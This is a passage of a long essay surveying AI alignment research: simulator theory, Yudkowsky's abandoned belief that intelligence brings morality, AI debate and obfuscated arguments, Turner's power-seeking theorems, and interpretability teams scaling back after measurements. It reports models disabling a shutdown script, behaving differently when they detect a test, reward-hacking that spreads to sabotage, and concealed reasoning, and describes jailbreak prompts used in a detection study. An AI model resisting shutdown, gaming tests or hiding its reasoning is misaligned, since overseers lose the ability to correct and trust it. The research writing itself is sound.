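They described how that mechanism could mislead people even if no character lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so checking the character's honesty would reveal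 no problem, but the system as a whole would still be concealing information.

One experiment counts against treating a finished assistant as a pure predictor. Researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide which task Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, which also swapped the sides of the coin, the model consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Its base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

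A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, because nothing about the user's character makes heads more likely. But the trained model's preferences had affected text that was not the assistant's. Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. All goals would then still belong to characters, but the defenders would have to give up the clean separation that janus described, in which the network is indifferent to what happens in the text.

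Other observations suggest that the separation partly survives. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file, as a base model might. In one comparison of models before and after the later training, fewer than 1 per cent of the features examined were new. But researchers may find it easier to recognise features that resemble human concepts, which would make a model look more like a collection of characters than it is.

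Emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning supports extending simulator theory to models trained with rewards, but it does not distinguish the theory from every rival. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, permission to cheat prevented most other misconduct. Simulator theory can explain this result because permitted cheating is not a sign of bad character, but shard theory can explain it too. Simulator theory better explains why cheating without permission led to sabotage, since a person who does one is more likely to do the other.

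A 2025 sequence on simulators and agents proposed a way to measure the difference between them. A simulator should produce characters with unrelated goals, whereas an agent should pursue one goal across many situations. A reader objected that the network could be a simulator and each of its characters an agent, and the sequence's writers agreed that the two would often be hard to tell apart. A test would have to vary the character and the situation separately and check whether any goal persisted across all the characters.

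Marks and colleagues expected much larger amounts of reinforcement learning to leave more room for goals that do not belong to any character. Such training grew substantially in 2025, but they had not noticed the persona model becoming a worse guide to Claude's behaviour, though they had not measured this. They thought the persona model might fail first on tasks that no human character offers a pattern for, such as controlling machinery in hundreds of factories or interpreting raw genetic data.

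## Positions that their own authors withdrew because of an argument

Turner and janus stopped developing their theories while still believing them. But Yudkowsky gave up the belief that had led him to co-found MIRI, and two researchers working on debate, a method for supervising AI systems, gave up many of their hopes for it. Both changes of mind rest on published arguments that others can check. Turner also came to doubt the relevance of some theorems he had proved before shard theory.

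### Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence brings morality

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and its purpose was to bring about AI smarter than people as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He had worked out his reasons by 1997, and in 2008 he reconstructed them in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
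2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than another. People can therefore ignore this case when they make decisions.
3. They should act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Humans are still arguing about the meaning after 2,500 years of philosophy, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could solve it.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

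He also argued that people who feared the machine would wipe out humanity were saying either that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, and that if nothing was right, they had no grounds for objecting.

The arithmetic of the second step is correct. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that life has a meaning. If it does, building the machine is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4. If it doesn't, both are worth 0, so the expected values are 5 and 2. Yudkowsky later noticed that the step also works if every outcome in a meaningless world is worth 100. The expected values become 55 and 52, and building is still better by 3. Only differences in value affect a decision, but he had been thinking of value as a kind of substance that outcomes contain.

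His more serious mistake was his unstated assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He had taken "right" to mean whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. If that assumption is false, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still ignore it.

Yudkowsky began to have doubts in 2000, over what looked like a minor problem. According to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret his help, so he tried to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give the AI in case it found no meaning. To do this, he had to think of morality for the first time as something that somebody had to specify.

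He did not give up the plan at once. In 2001 he still recommended designing an AI to be friendly mainly as a precaution, and he later accused himself of finding new justifications for the same plan whenever someone challenged it. This resembles Lakatos's account of how scientists protect the core of a research programme by changing the assumptions around it.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the decisive idea came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three push events towards a small set of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. For AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

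1. An AI can consist of a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a function that scores outcomes. It takes the action with the best predicted score.
2. Making the AI more intelligent improves its predictions and lets it consider more actions.
3. Neither improvement changes how it scores outcomes.
4. A more intelligent AI will therefore get more of whatever it scores highly, whether or not that is good.

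Suppose such a machine predicts that one plan will make a thousand paperclips and harm nobody, while another will make a billion and kill everyone. If it scores outcomes by the number of paperclips, it chooses the second plan, and better predictions would only make it more certain of that choice.

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky also notes that he had expected a superintelligence to reason its way to morality but had not asked where it would get the procedure for doing so. If he could not write that procedure into the first AI, that AI could not write it into its successor either.

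He concluded that his 1997 design would certainly have wiped out humanity by turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

One commenter objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become optimizers when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description. The objection limits what the argument proves, but the argument still refutes his old belief that any superintelligence would be moral, because one possible design that is both intelligent and indifferent to morality is enough to do so. The argument does not establish how likely developers are to build such a machine. A philosopher who thinks that nobody can truly understand morality without being moved by it could also deny that the machine would be fully intelligent.

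The dates are approximate. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places the final change in 2003, about when MIRI turned to alignment. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and could not bear to reread his old writing, and one commenter remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. But his writing from soon afterward confirms the change itself. In a text he dated to May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) already thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name for what he wanted to build than "artificial intelligence".

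Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and was undecided about his writing from 2002 and 2003. He also disowned his earlier way of reasoning, especially his willingness to stake everything on a best guess about concepts that confused him. He argued against a central claim of his and withdrew it, along with the whole plan that depended on it. This counts as a refutation, though the view had barely become a research framework.

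### The rules of debate

Debate addresses a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team also worked on, which is how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two systems against each other in a game:

1. Both systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
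3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training strengthens whatever helped it win.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration for every destination, but can settle the one point the debate has reached.

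The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting, but they had a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,600 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks for the number below 500,000, and she correctly says 41,538. Her mistake must then be in the upper half, so Bob asks her to divide that half again. After about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

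If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can use this kind of debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob must always know which half contains the mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate on people. Debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. The researchers found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen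 only the earlier part of the debate. With AI debaters, the opponent can instead question a copy of the debater saved at that earlier point.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they could not stop one strategy used by dishonest debaters, who can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

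In a simple example, the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a very large number from a code-breaking challenge, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody has found its factors.

1. He picks a number X and makes two claims: no factor is smaller than X, and no factor is larger.
2. The honest debater knows from the quick test that at least one claim is false. To say which, she would have to know roughly where the factors are.
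3. She guesses, and he divides the range she has chosen into two.
4. If they consider only the smaller of the two factors, she has about one chance in a million of still being in the right range after 20 guesses. She would need about a thousand correct guesses to reach the factor itself.
5. She almost certainly ends up challenging a true claim. The judge checks it, finds nothing wrong, and the liar wins.

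Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is notoriously hard and that her own proof is easy to check. They worried more about a general method for defending a false statement F. A debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each claim in a similar way, so that ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

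They constructed arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. The judge could not reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are correct is only 74 per cent.

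One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that her reasons for thinking so might be impossible to convey, for instance if years of solving physics problems had taught her that a certain approach gets messy. The evidence is limited because the researchers had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws, and because they tested people, who may be better or worse at this than AI systems.

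### What the researchers gave up

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people can follow step by step, even if the whole argument is far too large to write down. They now called this hope "overly optimistic". If the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full with that power.

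The researchers withdrew the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The factoring example is enough to show that this isn't always true. They didn't say that debate was useless, and people have continued to work on it. Irving and others had known for several years that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The trials showed that human debaters could exploit this difficulty in ordinary language.

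Irving, who now leads research at Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He thinks it may affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. Tests on present models cannot settle the question, because the models' reasoning breaks down after a few turns of debate. If nobody manages to build a long misleading argument in such a test, that is little evidence about systems that could build one.

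### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write everything down. In the simplest version, one system writes out its complete argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. Both systems still have to work through the whole argument, even if it has a million steps.

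This defeats the liar in the factoring example, who would have to write out a check of every possible factor, while the honest system only needs to write out the quick test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing.

They extended the result to questions on which people disagree. Suppose a system is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent objects, the researchers ask human raters, and the first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. This works well only if small errors in such estimates do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of the conclusion's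 sensitivity to those errors.

The guarantee also requires that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that the complete argument is short enough to write down and clear enough for a person to check in principle. A reader of the 2020 report had suggested a similar rule and was told that it works, but only for arguments of this length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the length limit is a serious restriction because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route of its own, while the version that people can follow is too long for it to produce.

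### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to make long arguments usable again. The debaters now have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims being true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
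4. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. Alice scores points if Bob's numbers turn out to be inconsistent or wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If she says that RSA-2048 has no factors, he can answer that this is certainly false. When she divides the range of the smaller factor into four parts, he gives each part a 25 per cent chance of containing it. She picks a part and divides it again, and after five rounds he gives the remaining part a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. If a check finds no factor there, his estimate was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing.

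This is a problem for honest provers, because Bob can also express small doubts about many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest Alice a win only if she can answer every smaller claim and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. A 90-step mathematical proof is much less stable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the proof could have as much as a 90 per cent chance of failing.

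If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable, so the method is better at rejecting false arguments than at accepting correct ones. The researchers suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new method for messier evidence. The method must break arguments into only a few claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computing grows about eightfold with each extra claim.

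The first version of the paper proposing this repair defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and changed the definition. The corrected theorem specifies exactly which arguments the method covers, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with only one system making the argument.

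### Turner's theorems about seeking power

Between 2019 and 2022, before and during the early months of shard theory, Turner worked on a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. This is the old worry that AI systems with very different goals might all try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any goal. Turner's main paper on it, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021.

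A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Informally, the result is that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep many options open.

In a simple example, a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to being switched off, and the other to a room with three exits, each leading to a different final outcome. The four outcomes have random rewards drawn in the same way, so each is equally likely to have the highest. The optimal policy therefore enters the room in three quarters of cases. With 99 exits, it would do so 99 per cent of the time. Turner measured power as the average reward an agent could obtain from its position across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes averages 0.75, while being switched off averages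 0.5.

A 2022 paper extended the results beyond optimal policies to a wider range of decision-makers. In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt "conflicted" about both papers. He was still proud of the mathematics but objected that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal. He had since come to believe that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it "stops (potentially) misleading people" into thinking that optimal policies help to forecast whether trained systems will seek power.

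The theorems are still true, but Turner withdrew the inference from them to systems that developers train. His reason, which others can assess, is the fourth of Chan's theses about shard theory, and the evidence for it is mixed. If very capable systems do learn to pursue reward, the theorems would become more relevant again.

Even then, the figure of three quarters would not be a forecast, because it weights all possible reward functions equally and developers do not choose rewards at random. If they reliably trained the robot to prefer being switched off when someone asks, the number of exits in the other room would not matter.

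The informal worry about instrumental convergence does not depend on the theorems. In the same 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the basic story seems right to him, because planning consists of finding intermediate goals that help with a larger one, and developers are training models hard to plan. He admitted that it is unclear whether a capable model would choose to cause a disaster. Turner's objection applies to a mathematical model of agents that maximise reward, so it does not refute an argument based on the planning ability of trained systems.

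## Interpretability goals that were cut back after measurements

Barnes and Christiano gave up some of their hopes for debate after trials with people and an argument about factoring. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, teams have changed course because of test scores. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its main method after a much simpler one beat it. By December it had also given up the method's underlying goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Anthropic's team cut back the same goal a year later, though less because of any one result.

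### Complete reverse-engineering

Nobody designs a trained network's internal workings, so in 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed to recover its computations in detail, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they hoped to explain unsafe behaviour and perhaps get warnings about models that nobody had built yet.

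Single neurons were the obvious place to start, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these patterns.

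### How a sparse autoencoder works

1. Take the network's activations, x, for one token at one layer.
2. Convert x into a much longer list of strengths, f, with one entry for each component. Most of the strengths are zero.
3. Multiply each component's strength by its direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations, and add up the results. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction.
4. Adjust the conversion and the directions to reduce the loss, and repeat with other text.

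In its simplest form, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the components' strengths, weighted by λ. Every direction has a length of 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

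Suppose, with invented numbers, that a French recipe produces activations of 3 and 4. Component A has direction (1, 0) and represents French text, B has direction (0, 1) and represents cooking, and C has direction (0.6, 0.8) and represents French recipes. Let λ be 0.1.

| Active components | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
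| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The loss is lowest when C is active alone at slightly less than full strength, so the penalty makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when a perfect one was possible. The penalty also keeps A inactive even though the recipe is in French, so anyone who used A to detect French would miss it. Researchers call this fault feature absorption. DeepMind's newer autoencoders penalise the number of active components instead of their total strength. That removes the reason to weaken C, but C alone still gives a lower loss than A and B together.

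The errors are large in real models. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace a language model's activations at one layer with the best reconstruction then available, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

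### Detecting harmful intent

Researchers had mostly compared autoencoders by their error at a given level of sparsity. This shows which of two autoencoders is better, but not whether either is good enough to be useful. Researchers also can't check the components against the concepts a model really uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if the method was going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible. They chose to test it on detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, and published the results in March 2025.

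The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from standard collections and disguised some of them. They added jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training, to some harmful requests. They made others harmless but kept the alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

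The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples, which takes little compute. Both kinds of detector used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download.

Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts, because it can use every activation. They expected detectors that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's components to do better on unfamiliar prompts. Such a detector should pick out the idea of harm, whereas a probe might also learn patterns that happened to accompany harmful requests in the training data.

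The scores below measure how often a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The lower rows show how much a linear probe's score drops when it is applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

| | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
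| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original autoencoders | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with autoencoders retrained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe was almost perfect on all the prompts. Detectors that used a single component could not fit even the training prompts well. With about 20 components, they fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too few conversations, so it trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. Based on the losses in the table, one possible cause is that the reconstruction discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

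The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing misleading clues in the data. One of the components that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. This also helped the probes, which might otherwise have learned the clues and generalised less well. But another group had found similar clues with simpler tools, so the autoencoders were probably not essential even for this.

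### What the result could and could not settle

Smith and colleagues could not say why the autoencoders did worse. The model might represent harmful intent only as a mixture of many other concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no component for it. Or the model might have a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoders learned badly, which better training could fix. They guessed that there were several causes.

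A reader objected that the test was unfair. A linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which may differ slightly from the human ones. Those concepts could predict the model's behaviour better than human ones, so the reader suggested testing whether the autoencoder's components predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request. That would be a better test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works internally, but the team's original prediction would still have failed.

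One failed task was not enough to change the team's plans, and Smith and colleagues said so. But other groups had reported poor results at the same time, on steering models and on making them forget information. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with standard detectors on a wide range of datasets. Simple methods matched them even on tasks where they had first looked promising, such as finding accidental clues in data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, members of the same group recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder.)

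The DeepMind team set aside basic research on autoencoders for the time being. It kept them as one tool among several and said it might return to that research if someone found an important and tractable way to improve them. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders because researchers hoped they would make every other problem in interpretability easier.

### DeepMind's "pragmatic" turn

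The larger change came on 1 December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe. They recommended that researchers choose a proxy task for each project, which is a task measurable on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first and developing elaborate ones only when those fail.

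One of their examples was a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this awareness. The rate then rose to about 8 per cent. The vector worked without a deep understanding of the model, and autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

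In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought, guessed that two conflicting instructions were causing this, and added a sentence giving shutdown priority. The model then always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internals.

Nanda and colleagues also explained why they had become pessimistic about complete understanding. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Autoencoders' errors showed no sign of disappearing as the autoencoders grew. The most important behaviours now involve large models that reason at length and use tools, and existing techniques work poorly on these. They thought the team had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between error and sparsity without learning whether autoencoders could do what the team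 wanted.

The team also cut back its goals because it wanted results within about ten years and cared most about the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five. They answered the question of whether they were giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". Neel Nanda, the team's leader, considered the most ambitious version of the project probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

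### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued a full understanding of models for longer than almost anyone. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of his reasons concerned problems that had become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of its misconduct. Claude models had also broken into real computer systems, and investigators needed to know what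 the models had been "thinking" when they did it.

These measurements describe the models. They give Anthropic a reason to want internal monitoring soon, but they aren't evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

The team also had a method that was working better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so a paragraph of text replaces the list of components used in a sparse autoencoder. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and other methods confirmed these findings. Anthropic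 now uses monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Replies from defenders

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who helped develop the persona selection model, replied on the forum to the March results. He agreed that people who had expected autoencoders to give a complete and accurate account of a model should change their minds. He had never expected that, and regarded autoencoders as a sophisticated way of sorting activations into groups.

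Marks thought they would be most useful where no data can separate what developers want a model to learn from what they don't. For example, a network trained to recognise professions from biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor a man may learn to recognise gender instead. Training on this data can't correct the mistake, but researchers can look for the components that represent gender and switch them off. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which made him less confident that the technique would succeed on harder problems.

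Four days after DeepMind's December statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works now.

Gao thought progress had been fast. A 2022 study had explained one simple behaviour of a language model in terms of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 of them. His group could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new, sparser models, and nobody has yet shown that the approach extends to existing ones. He also acknowledged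 that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao takes this as proof that there is a clear target to aim at, but it is equally good evidence for DeepMind's view that the goal is very far away.

A commenter questioned whether the goal makes sense. A large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and answering even one question about it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If researchers accept less certainty, the ambitious approach becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

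Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field went wrong earlier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He and a colleague had found the best-known example in 2019, a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later part of the network to recover the car signal from those neurons, but when he re-examined the example, he found no part that does.

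He then looked at Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimated that about 90 per cent have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related ones. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study he co-authored, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

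If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a problem that networks mostly don't have, and their failure is little evidence about whether people can understand networks completely. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Labeling every neuron would also still leave much to explain about how billions of connections produce a plan or a lie.

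### What the teams gave up

The March test refuted one prediction the team had made in advance, that detectors built from a few components would work better on unfamiliar prompts. The team had explained why it expected this, and later listed the prediction as a mistake.

Researchers still use autoencoders, but in a smaller role. Three weeks after the December statement, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of autoencoders and related tools for other researchers. Many researchers use autoencoders to look for things they had not anticipated, as OpenAI's group did when it found the "toxic persona" feature.

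DeepMind's team abandoned the goal of complete reverse-engineering, while Anthropic's gave it lower priority. Neither team showed that the goal is unattainable, and Nanda and colleagues said it might still be achievable with more time and money. They changed course because progress was disappointing, for reasons they could only partly identify, and because they judged that other work would produce useful results sooner. MIRI's leaders had reasoned in much the same way when they closed their confidential programme, but DeepMind's team published the measurements that had disappointed it.

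The goal rests on a framework which holds that a network's behaviour comes from internal parts that people can find and understand. Nobody at either company withdrew this framework, and the near-perfect linear probe supports it by showing that one direction in the activations is enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cammarata's attack on superposition is more fundamental than any criticism in the two teams' announcements, but he made it to defend the ambitious goal.

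### Why these teams could change course

A different score was needed to reveal the autoencoders' shortcomings. Their reconstruction error, the older measure, had fallen steadily throughout 2024, so a team that tracked only that would have seen only improvement.

The probe mattered just as much. A detector that uses 20 components and does well on familiar prompts looks impressive by itself, and this one looked like a failure only when compared with the probe, which was simpler, took less compute and performed better. There was never such a comparison for shard theory, because its supporters and critics had no agreed task on which a rival theory could beat it.

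The researchers also had little to lose by reporting disappointing results. Six of the eight people who signed the March report also signed the December statement, so they had kept their posts and moved to other questions. Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google gives the team a lot of freedom and that they were not trying to prove themselves useful to the company, though employees would be unlikely to write the opposite. Subhash Kantamneni, whose study had found little use for sparse autoencoders, later helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. A theorist whose reputation and grants depend on one framework has more to lose by reporting that it failed. One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for the December statement and remarked that "most people pivot quietly".

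The emphasis on scores has a drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that if every project has to beat a simple method at changing a model's behaviour, researchers will stop doing work that only increases understanding. It adds that Anthropic's new tool can describe thoughts the model never had. Richard Ngo objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. There may be no good proxy task for claims about systems far more capable than today's.

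### The parameters of the "bio anchors" forecast

Where a theory consists of explicit quantities, a later reader can find out which of them was wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a forecast of when developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People called it "bio anchors" because it started from comparisons with biology. It worked roughly like this:

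1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using for instance the computing power of the human brain or the total computation performed by evolution.
2. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Forecast how fast computation will become cheaper.
4. Forecast how much money developers will spend on one training run.
5. Find the year in which they can afford what they need.

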